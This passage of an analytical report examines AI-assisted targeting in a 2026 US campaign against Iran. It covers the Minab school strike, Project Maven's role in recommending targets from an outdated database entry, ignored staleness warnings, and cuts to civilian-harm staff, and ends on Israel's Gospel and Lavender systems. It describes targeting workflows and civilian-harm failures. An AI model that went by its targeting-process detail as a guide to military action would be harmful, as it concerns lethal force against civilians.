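The officials who gave the totals did not separate new targets from prepared ones, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Air Force Times, citing The Washington Post, reported that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours. Those could have been hundreds of new targets, or new coordinates for places already on a list. At least one target that day, the school in Minab, reportedly came from old intelligence. The daily average fell after the first day, as would be expected if US forces began with a stock of prepared targets and used it up, but a shortage of munitions or of worthwhile targets would produce the same pattern.

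However, General Michael Kurilla, who led CENTCOM before Cooper, said at Vanderbilt University in April that the command had built a system "to dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours", with capacity for more, and that Cooper was using it against Iran. If Kurilla meant "dynamically" in the doctrinal sense, CENTCOM had planned to handle a thousand new targets a day, the same load as in the example. But he may have been speaking loosely, and his figure was a stated capacity. The average over the whole campaign was about a third of it.

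Preparing targets in advance reduces the checking but doesn't eliminate it, because somebody has to recheck an old target before the strike. Suppose 700 of the thousand were prepared and needed ten minutes each to confirm that nothing had changed, while 300 were new and needed 30. The total is about 267 hours, or 11 people working round the clock instead of 21. If staff skip the recheck of prepared targets, the total drops to 150 hours.

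The mix of targets also affects when checking was under most strain, which may have been after the first day. US forces struck roughly 290 targets a day in the last 26 days of the 38-day campaign. If most of those were new, even a quiet day in late March may have required more new checks than 28 February.

### The military case for speed

The argument for Maven most relevant to verification is that it gives people more time to think. In a March 2026 interview, Cukor estimated that analysts used to spend 97% of their time "scraping together" data from many places and 3% analysing it. On this view, the old process was slow without being careful, and software that gathers the data leaves people more time for judgement. CSIS also concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality".

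Retired General Joseph Votel, who led CENTCOM from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that US forces often left "a lot of information on the floor" because they had too few analysts to review it. In 2022, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Unexamined footage can contain evidence that a building is a clinic as easily as evidence that it is a depot. Searching more of it could therefore protect civilians if someone asks the software to look for signs of civilian use as well as for targets.

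Speed also has value in combat, where military theory has long taught that the side that observes, decides and acts fastest gains an advantage. Cooper said that AI let US leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Hegseth told senators in April that the US "absolutely" had to stay ahead in AI and named targeting cycles among its uses. The clearest benefit on record is faster threat warnings for aircrews, which has little to do with choosing targets. Lieutenant General Michael Conley of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time to get those warnings to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*.

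Officials have consistently said that humans decide what to strike. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", Cooper said in the March video. Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." A Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former CENTCOM intelligence director, said that a commander will ultimately answer for a strike. David Deptula, the retired general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguished AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it, and said commanders and operators must keep "appropriate human judgment".

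These statements don't address the concern about pace, and some of the officials' other claims make it harder to dismiss. Stanley told Congress that Maven had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", which leaves no time for a 30-minute check if it covers everything from detection to approval. There may be plenty of time for one if Stanley meant only the gathering and sorting of information. Cooper said only that AI could reduce "processes" to seconds, which fits this narrower reading. Stanley also reported a fall from weeks to hours, which is more believable for a process that involves people.

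Cukor's estimate allows a rough test of the claim that people gain time. If it applied to the Iraq cell, 2,000 people spending 3% of their working time on analysis did as much of it as about 60 full-time analysts. A cell of 20 people who only analysed would do a third as much for the same output. The estimate was offhand and not about that cell, so the exact fraction means little. But Maven gives people more time per target only if the armed forces keep enough staff. With 200 people, the same software would have allowed more than three times as much thought about each target as in 2003, with a tenth of the staff.

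Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, a serving Air Force officer, accepts the advantages of speed in the Washington Institute's analysis but argues that analysts must still know when to question the machine's recommendations. Doing so takes both skill and time. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, told CNN that commanders or their advisers also have to know where their intelligence comes from, whether or not AI has curated it. On a single screen that merges 179 sources, a user may have to search for that information, which would use up part of the same half hour.

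## The strike on the Minab school and what investigators found

US forces struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, one of a thousand or more targets they hit that day. Satellite images, videos and witness accounts show fairly firmly what happened in the strike, but it is much less certain why the building was on a target list. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and nearly everything known about the cause comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

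### The morning of the strike

The first strikes of the war landed at about 9:45 a.m. on a Saturday, the start of the Iranian working week, as children were on their way to school. Shajareh Tayyebeh taught girls on the upper floor and boys on the lower, though most reports call it a girls' school. Between 170 and 264 pupils were in the building, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*.

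The most detailed timeline comes from Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, which worked with Sky News and published its findings in July. School staff heard of attacks on Tehran soon after 10:00 and decided at about 11:00 to close the school. Parents were still on their way when missiles began landing in the area at around 11:22. Nine strikes followed within a minute and a half, and the school was the fourth building hit. Iranian authorities had earlier put the first strikes at roughly 10:45, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, a copy of an article in The Independent.

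The weapon was almost certainly a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that flies to coordinates loaded in advance. The New York Times (2026) verified a video posted by Iran's semi-official Mehr News Agency that shows a Tomahawk hitting the naval base beside the school. The video doesn't show the strike on the school. Experts who looked at satellite photos of the ruins told the Associated Press that the tight pattern of damage was consistent with a targeted airstrike (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Neither Israel nor Iran is known to have similar missiles, according to *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation republished by The Business Standard. One analyst Reuters consulted also identified a Tomahawk but did not rule out a previously unseen missile.

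Later investigations found that two missiles hit the school. Two Red Crescent medics and a victim's parent told Middle East Eye that the second hit after the principal had moved surviving pupils to a prayer room and begun phoning their families. More strikes hit the area that afternoon. Forensic Architecture argues that US forces could have reconsidered before these later strikes, because Iranian media were calling the building a girls' school from 1:47 p.m. That argument depends on when the later strikes happened, since The New York Times found that the neighbouring base was hit again within about two hours of the first strikes, which would be before the news reports appeared.

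Iranian officials changed the death toll several times, and AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) says the agency could not reach the site to check the toll. In April, Minab's prosecutor gave a final figure of 156: 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a clinic worker and an unborn child.

Most of the other published figures are earlier. Al Jazeera (2026) reported 165 dead and at least 95 wounded, citing Iranian authorities. Military Times, in a story reposted by an Argentine defence university (UNDEF, *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*), reported at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12, citing UN and Iranian officials. State media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. The number 168 is a total in one account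 and a count of children in the other, so one label is probably wrong. The Independent reported 175 dead, citing Iran's ambassador to the UN. The estimate of 120 in some later articles covers only children and agrees with the prosecutor's count.

### From naval base to elementary school

The school building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images from 2013 show roads leading to it from other parts of the base. By September 2016 a partition separated it from the base, according to a New York Times analysis carried by TribLive, and a sports field and other play areas appeared over time. Forensic Architecture found that by 2018 the yard walls were pink on the girls' side and blue on the boys'. Human Rights Watch counted three entrances that people could use without passing through the base.

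An analyst who saw only a wall and a pitch might still have mistaken the school for part of the base, since bases also have pitches and internal walls. An internet search would have removed the doubt, because the school had its own website and had been active on social media for years. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) notes that a scan of Iranian business listings also turned it up. The article describes the school as inside the Guard's compound, which was true in 2013 but not in 2026.

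A missile also struck a nearby civilian clinic while it was treating people wounded at the school. The clinic had been walled off from the base between 2022 and 2024, though it kept a connection to the Guard, whose commander-in-chief opened it in January 2025. The damage to both buildings suggests that the mistake was not limited to one mislabeled building, and that US planners may have been using outdated information about the whole compound.

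The military role of the rest of the compound is also uncertain. Minab's mayor said it had been closed for about 15 years. Forensic Architecture identified a headquarters of the Guard's navy there but judged its work "likely administrative". Human Rights Watch said that if the base was in military use, the Iranian authorities had put the children at unnecessary risk by running a school next to it.

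### The old database entry and the missed note

The US had classified the building in Minab as an Iranian naval facility and kept that classification after it became a school. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the Pentagon's database of possible targets, MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. These details about the database come from a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

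According to the same report, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the target database, so the information never reached commanders. The Decoder's headline describes a note identifying the site as a school, but the article mentions only that the analyst flagged changes. The difference matters because a note that plainly identified a school should have taken the building off any target list, while a note about a new wall and entrance would only have been a reason to look again.

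Staff reviewed the building several times and had the chance to catch the error, but nobody updated the database. The New York Times reported that the imagery they used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, three years after the partition went up, and should have shown both the wall and the sports field. The age of the imagery alone would then not explain the mistake. Whoever reviewed it must have missed the changes or not looked closely.

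Former military officials told Albergotti that the compound was probably a deliberate target, on a list that CENTCOM has compiled over decades and that military lawyers examine. Reviewers usually look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send anything odd for a computer comparison of old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone requested that comparison for the Minab compound. Without it, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

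People familiar with the preliminary findings told the New York Times that CENTCOM officers then created the strike coordinates from outdated DIA data (reprinted by Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, 2026). The anonymous accounts differ on what planners thought they were hitting. The Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), was told that the school building was on the target list and that officials had taken it for an arms depot. Another of its sources said there was at first "some confusion on why it was on the target list". Two Israeli officials told the Post that the US had not discussed the target with the Israeli military or asked it to cross-check, so Israeli records were not used to verify the target either.

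It is also unknown whether intelligence agencies vetted the target, a step that is optional under US doctrine. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but the review may not have included formal vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the first day of a new campaign. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He called targeting a moribund career field after two decades of counterterrorism and recalled that the jobs were hard to fill by 2017.

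In July, CNN reported a different failure, in which users of military intelligence systems had ignored warnings that the information on the target was out of date. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which relays CNN's account, analysts had been unable to update all the information before the strikes began. One source told CNN that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened: "It was obviously old info."

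Both accounts could be true, but they call for different fixes. Linking the analyst's tool to the target database would have helped the 2019 note reach the people choosing targets, but it would not have helped users who had already seen a warning and carried on. They needed either a rule that a stale entry could not go forward until someone had rechecked it, or enough time and staff to do the rechecking. It would help to know how common such warnings were. If most old entries carried one, users may have learned to click past them, but ignoring a rare warning would be much harder to excuse.

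The DIA has not explained the entry. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws in the database and the late replacement, a spokesperson referred in general terms to the thorough analysis by the agency's assigned analysts.

### How the US account changed

At first the Pentagon and the Israeli military both pleaded ignorance. On 1 March a CENTCOM spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, said the command was aware of reports of civilian harm and was looking into them. On 4 March, Hegseth told reporters that the Pentagon was investigating and added, "We, of course, never target civilian targets." At a Pentagon press conference the same day, the military showed a map of its strikes in Iran that did not name Minab but had a red diamond where the city is.

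The next day Reuters reported that US investigators believed American forces were probably responsible. President Trump nevertheless said on 7 March that the strike was "done by Iran", whose munitions he called inaccurate, and later suggested that Iran might have used its own Tomahawks. He gave no evidence. The map and the video were already strong evidence against his account, and the US had been striking southern Iran while Israel concentrated on the north.

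On 11 March the New York Times reported the preliminary finding that the US was responsible. Investigators described a targeting mistake during strikes on the adjacent base, and officials told the paper it was probably a human error of a kind common in war. Two days later Hegseth promised a thorough investigation, which the Washington Post read as a tacit admission. Trump eventually said that "mistakes are made" and that nobody had done it on purpose. He also said he would accept the inquiry's findings.

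The Pentagon's private and public positions diverged early. Bloomberg later reported that personnel knew within hours that the US had carried out the strike. If so, they knew a week before the president blamed Iran, although it is not clear who had told him what.

### Investigations outside the Pentagon

News organisations and human rights groups reached the same conclusion about responsibility without access to US records. Bellingcat, an investigative group that works from public images and videos, located the footage of the missile beside the school and identified the missile as a Tomahawk. Amnesty International concluded in March that the US had carried out the strike and that it "could and should" have known the building was a school. The Associated Press published a reconstruction in July, a few days before Forensic Architecture and Sky News published theirs.

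Investigators have disagreed more about intent. In its first investigation, published three days after the strike, Al Jazeera suggested that the US or Israel had either relied on intelligence from before 2013 or bombed the school deliberately. Later reporting on the database makes old intelligence a much more likely explanation. The satellite-imagery specialist Jeffrey Lewis had already told NPR that the strikes were precise but an error was more likely than a deliberate attack on a school.

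In September, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran went further than the journalists on the law, reporting reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime. It found that the missiles were aimed at the school building and had not strayed from another target. It also found that US forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. A finding of recklessness doesn't require anyone to have known that children were inside.

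Oona Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, had said earlier that an honest mistake would not necessarily be a war crime but that "a reckless lack of care" over old data might be. On that view, CNN's report of ignored warnings is among the most important claims about the strike, because people who were told their information was out of date can less easily claim an honest mistake. CNN's report still relies on unnamed sources. Pentagon investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, and their findings should show whether warnings were ignored.

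### The unpublished report

The Pentagon is conducting the inquiry under Army Regulation 15-6, a procedure for administrative investigations whose findings can be grounds for discipline. By 19 June it was in its final stages (KABC, *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike*, 2026). At the start of July, the administration had still said nothing (95.5 WSB, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, 2026). On 13 July, 25 senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked for the findings and for CENTCOM's plans to prevent a repeat (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters, 2026). Some members of Congress feared that the Pentagon would classify the report.

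On 18 September, Bloomberg published the fullest account of what officials were saying. They described "a cascade of preventable failures", in which many small bad decisions added up. They cited gaps in the information about the site, cuts to civilian-protection staff, over-reliance on AI, and a rush to compile targets after Trump asked for an overwhelming air assault in the last days of February. The role of the last two factors is disputed.

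In mid-October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be released until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's story, adds that the report had been nearly finished for months. Protecting intelligence sources or the rights of people who may face discipline could be a legitimate reason for delay, but neither depends on the election date.

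On 9 November, Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, cited the strike in an article of impeachment against Hegseth, alleging that changes to the Pentagon's system for protecting civilians had contributed to the deaths. "There's no fog of war on the first day," Massie told reporters. The Pentagon had still not formally accepted responsibility and said its investigation was continuing. It does not appear to have released the report or announced any disciplinary action since.

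## The dispute over whether AI contributed to the Minab strike

Nearly all the reporting on Minab traces the strike to an outdated record that labelled the school as part of a naval base. People disagree about why nobody corrected the record and whether AI contributed to the strike. One explanation is that AI selected the target. Another is that AI let commanders plan so many strikes that staff had no time to recheck old entries. Several officials have blamed human error with old data, as in earlier wars, and said that AI was probably not involved. Others blame the Pentagon for weakening its safeguards.

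More than one of these explanations can be true. The missiles may have hit the school only because the record was wrong, software recommended the target, reviewers rushed their work and the office that might have objected had lost its staff. Some of the disagreement is also about wording. The claim that AI did not mistake a school for a base is compatible with the claim that AI recommended a target whose record was already wrong.

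### AI as the source of the target

No published account describes image-recognition software mislabelling the school building as military, the simplest version of the charge against AI, though Air Force Times mentions the school in the same passage as Maven's 60% recognition rate. According to The New York Times, the DIA passed the building to CENTCOM with a "target coding" that already marked it as military, so the software had no need to recognise it.

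The evidence better supports the claim that Maven recommended the incorrect entry without altering it. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that Maven suggested targets during the planning, issued precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a Guardian story reposted by Reader Supported News, explains how an outdated entry can remain in use. Specialists designate a building years in advance, and nobody may look at it again until planners consider a strike. The planners can then use Maven, with the help of tools such as Claude, to generate lists from the database and sort them by distance or probability of destruction. Neither measure depends on the building's current use, so an outdated entry can rank as high as a current one.

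EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a September investigation by Bloomberg, in which people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that Maven had recommended the Minab site for the first day. They also said that some CENTCOM personnel had trusted the recommendations too much, and that Maven had cut the work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. The Arms Control Association likewise wrote in May that the school had gone onto an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, though the same article calls AI's role in the strike unclear.

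These accounts rely on unnamed sources. They also seem to conflict with the New York Times report that CENTCOM officers created the coordinates, unless the officers did so by accepting what Maven offered. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That is consistent with Bloomberg's account, which does not say that the software ordered the attack, since staff who trust a recommendation too much are still making the decision themselves.

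It is less clear what the recommendation changed. A former senior defence official told the Post that it would be surprising if the facility had not already been on a target list, and cautioned against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved. The Guard's navy was a top US target, so planners working without Maven might well have chosen the same compound. The recommendation made a difference if it replaced a step at which someone would have asked what was in the building, or if it moved a minor site up to the first morning, but nobody has published evidence of either.

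### Too little time to recheck

Many critics who link the strike to AI worry about speed, and their argument does not depend on the software having chosen the school. Steven Feldstein, a witness at the September hearing, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review a target and that "the consequence is that mistakes will be made." Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, quoted by the Arms Control Association, fears that approval could become "a mere formality" as people rely on the machine's output.

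There is good evidence of haste. Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026) cites a July CNN report that Pentagon leaders kept pressing junior officers for targets just before the war and for weeks after it began. Analysts could not update every entry, so they began with missile launchers, aircraft and other moving targets that threatened US forces most directly. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), also citing CNN, reports that fixed sites came later and that commanders bypassed the warnings about old data to "speed things up".

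The Washington Post had reported something similar in March. Planners had added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the attack, and one person familiar with the process said the volume could have overwhelmed the analysts. Three people who knew how vetting works said older targets may not have received an updated check, given the speed and scale of the operation.

The compound in Minab was not urgent enough to recheck before the war, yet US forces hit it less than two hours after the first strikes. A launcher may be gone by the afternoon, but this compound had stood there for more than a decade. Planners could have waited a day while someone found a recent photograph, unless they had a particular reason to fear that the Guard would empty the compound.

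However, none of this establishes that AI caused the haste. Bloomberg's sources connected the rush to President Trump's request for an overwhelming air assault, which a president could have made without Maven. The software probably mattered because it made the request achievable. If CSIS is right that Maven allowed ten times as many targets in a day, the older process would have handled about a hundred, and the same analysts would have had ten times as long for each. A list of a hundred might or might not have included a minor naval compound.

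The shortage of time in February 2026 can explain why the last check failed, but not why earlier checks had left the record wrong for more than nine years. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen cites a US official who said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

### Old data and human error

The argument that AI did not contribute to the strike starts with the target, a fixed compound that had probably been on a list for decades. Albergotti reports that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and quotes former officers and people familiar with the campaign who blame the analysts who compile target lists from satellite photographs. According to The New York Times, investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were at fault, and officials thought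 a common human error was more likely.

The entry may also have gone out of date simply because the DIA had given Iran's navy less attention than Iran's missiles, China or North Korea. When the agency's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against newer images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, but in the opening days of a war they sometimes don't. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that staff commonly work with outdated imagery. He said that imagery is only a starting point for a trained targeter, and called the strike a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards".

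Matthew Fecteau, a US Army officer who works with AI, reaches a similar conclusion in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026). He blames flawed intelligence and the fog of war. He also writes that people validated the strike using satellite images and intelligence reviews, which, if true, means that human review was not enough to prevent the error.

#### The Belgrade embassy bombing

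In 1999, during the Kosovo war, US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had meant to identify the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, but it relied on outdated maps and what The New York Times calls poor tradecraft, and gave the military the embassy's location instead. Military planners ordered the strike because they assumed the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told a congressional committee that the upkeep of databases had "suffered in recent years as our work force has been spread thin".

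In both cases, staff passed on a wrong label, and the people who received it treated it as verified. The errors arose differently, since the school building had once belonged to the base, while the embassy had never been the arms agency's headquarters. Even so, the Belgrade bombing shows that a strike like Minab does not require AI.

Tenet's complaint does not show that AI played no part in Minab. It described, 18 years before Project Maven, the same shortage of people to keep records current that worries today's critics. Faster targeting makes that shortage more dangerous. Suppose one database entry in 500 is badly wrong and nobody rechecks any of them. A force that strikes ten targets a day would hit a wrong one about every 50 days, while a force that strikes a thousand would hit about two a day.

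#### How well the claim has held up

The claim that the false label came from old data is about as well established as anything in the case, but the further claim that AI was not involved is weaker. The New York Times published the officials' view on 11 March, when the findings were preliminary, and Albergotti's sources were partly describing what would normally happen to a target of this kind. By 27 March there was still no confirmation either way, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Bloomberg's sources spoke months later and had been involved in the review. They could still be wrong or self-interested, because an officer facing discipline might prefer to blame the software. Officials whose plans depend on Maven have the opposite incentive.

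"Human error" and "too much trust in a machine" can also describe the same event. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. O'Connor notes that there was essentially no AI at the time and that investigators blamed mistakes by overwhelmed personnel. But Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, counts the case as automation bias, because the ship's combat system had marked the airliner with a fighter jet icon and the crew fired despite data that contradicted the icon.

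### Cuts to the staff who prevent civilian harm

Crootof, a law professor, argues that the Pentagon chose its targets through a deeply flawed process after scrapping the measures it had adopted to prevent this type of mistake. She therefore thinks the search for AI in the kill chain focuses on the wrong problem.

Those measures followed a 2019 law that directed the Pentagon to reduce civilian casualties. In August 2022 the department published an action plan, and it later adopted a formal policy and created about 166 posts. The plan had a military purpose as well as a humanitarian one. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification had caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. It also found that special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed fewer civilians.

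Hegseth then cut the civilian-harm teams by 90%, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). If that figure applies to all 166 posts, about 17 remained. Crootof instead writes that the Pentagon eliminated the positions and shut the institutions. CENTCOM went from ten specialists to one full-time employee before the war. Harici cites CNN's sources as saying that the remaining staff did what they could without adequate resources.

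The civilian-harm teams that lost posts helped draw up no-strike lists that included schools, worked with commanders to make sure targets were military, and told commanders where civilians were concentrated. Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site before the strike, and linked their absence to the staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

Hegseth said that the US takes every possible measure to prevent civilian casualties. When CNN asked about its findings, the Pentagon referred the questions to CENTCOM, which declined to comment during the investigation. Neither reply addresses the effect of the cuts. Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* reports that Hegseth advocates "maximum lethality" and has complained of "stupid rules of engagement". Verity Coyle of Human Rights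 Watch told the outlet that a sole focus on lethality is "inherently incompatible with civilian protection".

A full team might still not have saved the school. With a thousand targets on the first day alone, ten specialists would have had a hundred each. They were more likely to have helped by putting the school on the no-strike list beforehand, but the teams did not get the record corrected in the years when they had their staff. Keeping the entry current was probably the job of the DIA or CENTCOM's intelligence staff, as a person familiar with the process told the Post. The teams may have had no reason to look at Minab until planning for a strike there began, and by then most of their staff had gone. The cuts removed one of the last chances to catch the error, but it is hard to judge how likely the teams were to have caught it.

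### What the missed note implies

If the reviewers in 2026 had spent two hours on the target instead of two minutes and used the time to reread the target folder, they would still have found the same label and the same old imagery, because the analyst's 2019 note was in a separate system. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report.

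A fresh check of the site would have revealed the school even without the note. CNN described satellite images from December 2025, about two months before the strike, that show dozens of children playing in the schoolyard. The school also had a public website. Human Rights Watch (2026) invoked the duty of feasible verification after the strike, and checking sources like these is feasible in almost any circumstances.

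Rechecking old entries would also have taken little time. At ten minutes per target, a thousand entries would take about 167 hours, which 17 analysts could finish in one ten-hour day. The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites and building their target lists. Ten minutes would not settle a difficult case, but Minab was an easy one. On these figures, the planners had enough time but spent too little of it on the entries they already had.

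The reviewers did not need the note to know that something might be wrong, because the target-development system displayed warnings that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted", in CNN's words as Common Dreams quotes them. Xinhua's account suggests that both the old database and its replacement carried this warning for Iranian targets in general. If so, the warning did not single out the school, but it was a reason to recheck every Iranian target on the list.

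According to Harici, a target could go on the strike list only with a senior officer's approval. If CNN's sources are right, officers gave that approval while the warnings were still unresolved. The approval would then have been a formality, which fits the concern raised in Congress whether or not AI picked the school. This differs from automation bias as it is usually described, in which a tired reviewer trusts what the screen shows. The system displayed a reason for doubt, and commanders reportedly overrode it for "expediency", a word that The New Arab and others take from CNN.

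### The argument for more AI

Some people draw the opposite lesson from Minab. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than the current system of human analysts, and that a closer look at the imagery or an internet search would have revealed it. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare each target with services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. For Minab, the software would only have had to detect that a public listing showed a school where the military record showed a naval building.

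The military already had software that compared old and new images, but reviewers normally used it only on targets that looked odd, so it usually wasn't run on targets that raised no suspicion. Running it on every old entry would fix this. CENTCOM seems to have moved in this direction. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported in September that the command had tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

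The proposal is sound and weakens the idea that less software always makes targeting safer, but it concerns AI that the military could have used. Bloomberg reported that the AI actually in use received the false record and recommended the site. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which simply copies current military tasks can speed up such errors. He believes armed forces lack tools to prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

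Jack Shanahan, the first head of Project Maven, told the Post that the biggest challenge is supplying a model with current and accurate data. He dismissed the idea that AI could "magically solve the fog and friction of war". Fecteau doubts that AI caused the strike but worries that its recommendations seem certain, which encourages people to agree with them. A target that had passed an automated check could seem more certain than it was. Public maps contain mistakes, and an enemy could label a depot as a school, so someone would still have to investigate each mismatch. Human Rights Watch opposes targeting decisions based solely on automated recommendations.

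CNN reported that commanders bypassed an existing automated warning, which is the most awkward evidence for those who want more automated checks. A warning that named the school would be harder to ignore. It would protect civilians more reliably if the system also kept the target off the strike list until a person had resolved the warning and recorded how.

### Records that could settle the dispute

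The Pentagon should be able to answer most of these questions from its own files.

| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Maven's log for the target | Whether the software proposed the site or a planner picked it, and how highly it ranked |
| Edit history of the database entry | Who last reviewed the entry, when, and with which images |
| Log of warnings and overrides | How many targets carried a warning, and who approved them anyway |
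| Reviewers' activity before the strike | How long they spent on the target and whether they opened anything new |
| Requests to civilian-harm staff | Whether anyone asked them about the site, and whether they had time to answer |

Maven's log would be most useful for testing the claim that AI selected the school. That claim would be false if a planner copied the entry from a 2012 list and Maven only displayed it. Testing the argument about pace would also require a comparison. Investigators could count how many of the first day's other fixed targets had outdated entries, then check whether staff caught a larger share of the errors in targets they reviewed before the rush began. One strike, however well documented, cannot show whether Maven made such errors more or less common.

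Outsiders have none of this material. An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted an initial report in April, but the Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor. Cohen's sources said that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, in which DIA analysts examine all the relevant imagery and other evidence. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. The sources also said that CENTCOM had let only a handful of officers see the interviews with service members, so commanders still choosing targets in Iran could not use the interviews to avoid the same mistake.

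## Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems in Gaza

Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how long reviewers looked at the Minab target, but Israeli intelligence officers have told reporters what they checked before approving software-recommended targets in Gaza. One officer said the check took about 20 seconds. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) says its rules do not allow such a check.

The officers described two decision-support systems. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other physical sites as targets. Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

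### Gospel and the supply of targets

According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the Israeli military said in a post on 2 November 2023 that Gospel makes a recommendation to a human analyst, who decides whether to pass it on to soldiers in the field. A Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald found that Gospel draws on hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social media. A former military leader said the software could find signs of a buried rocket launcher in years of satellite images and do a week's work in 30 minutes.

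Under the older method, analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources and keep the entry up to date, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce about 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day during the 11-day war of May 2021. That is about 730 times the old rate. However, Kochavi was comparing ordinary years with a few days of war, and the number of targets does not show how many were sound.

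*A mass assassination factory*, a November 2023 investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, gives the number of targets Israel struck in each of its recent Gaza wars. The daily averages are derived from those totals.

| War | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
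| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

Intelligence sources told the magazine that the air force had run out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. In 2023 it kept up about three times the 2021 pace for five weeks. The New York Times, as summarised by Ynetnews, reported that the pre-war stock of targets lasted only days, and Gospel then helped to refill it.

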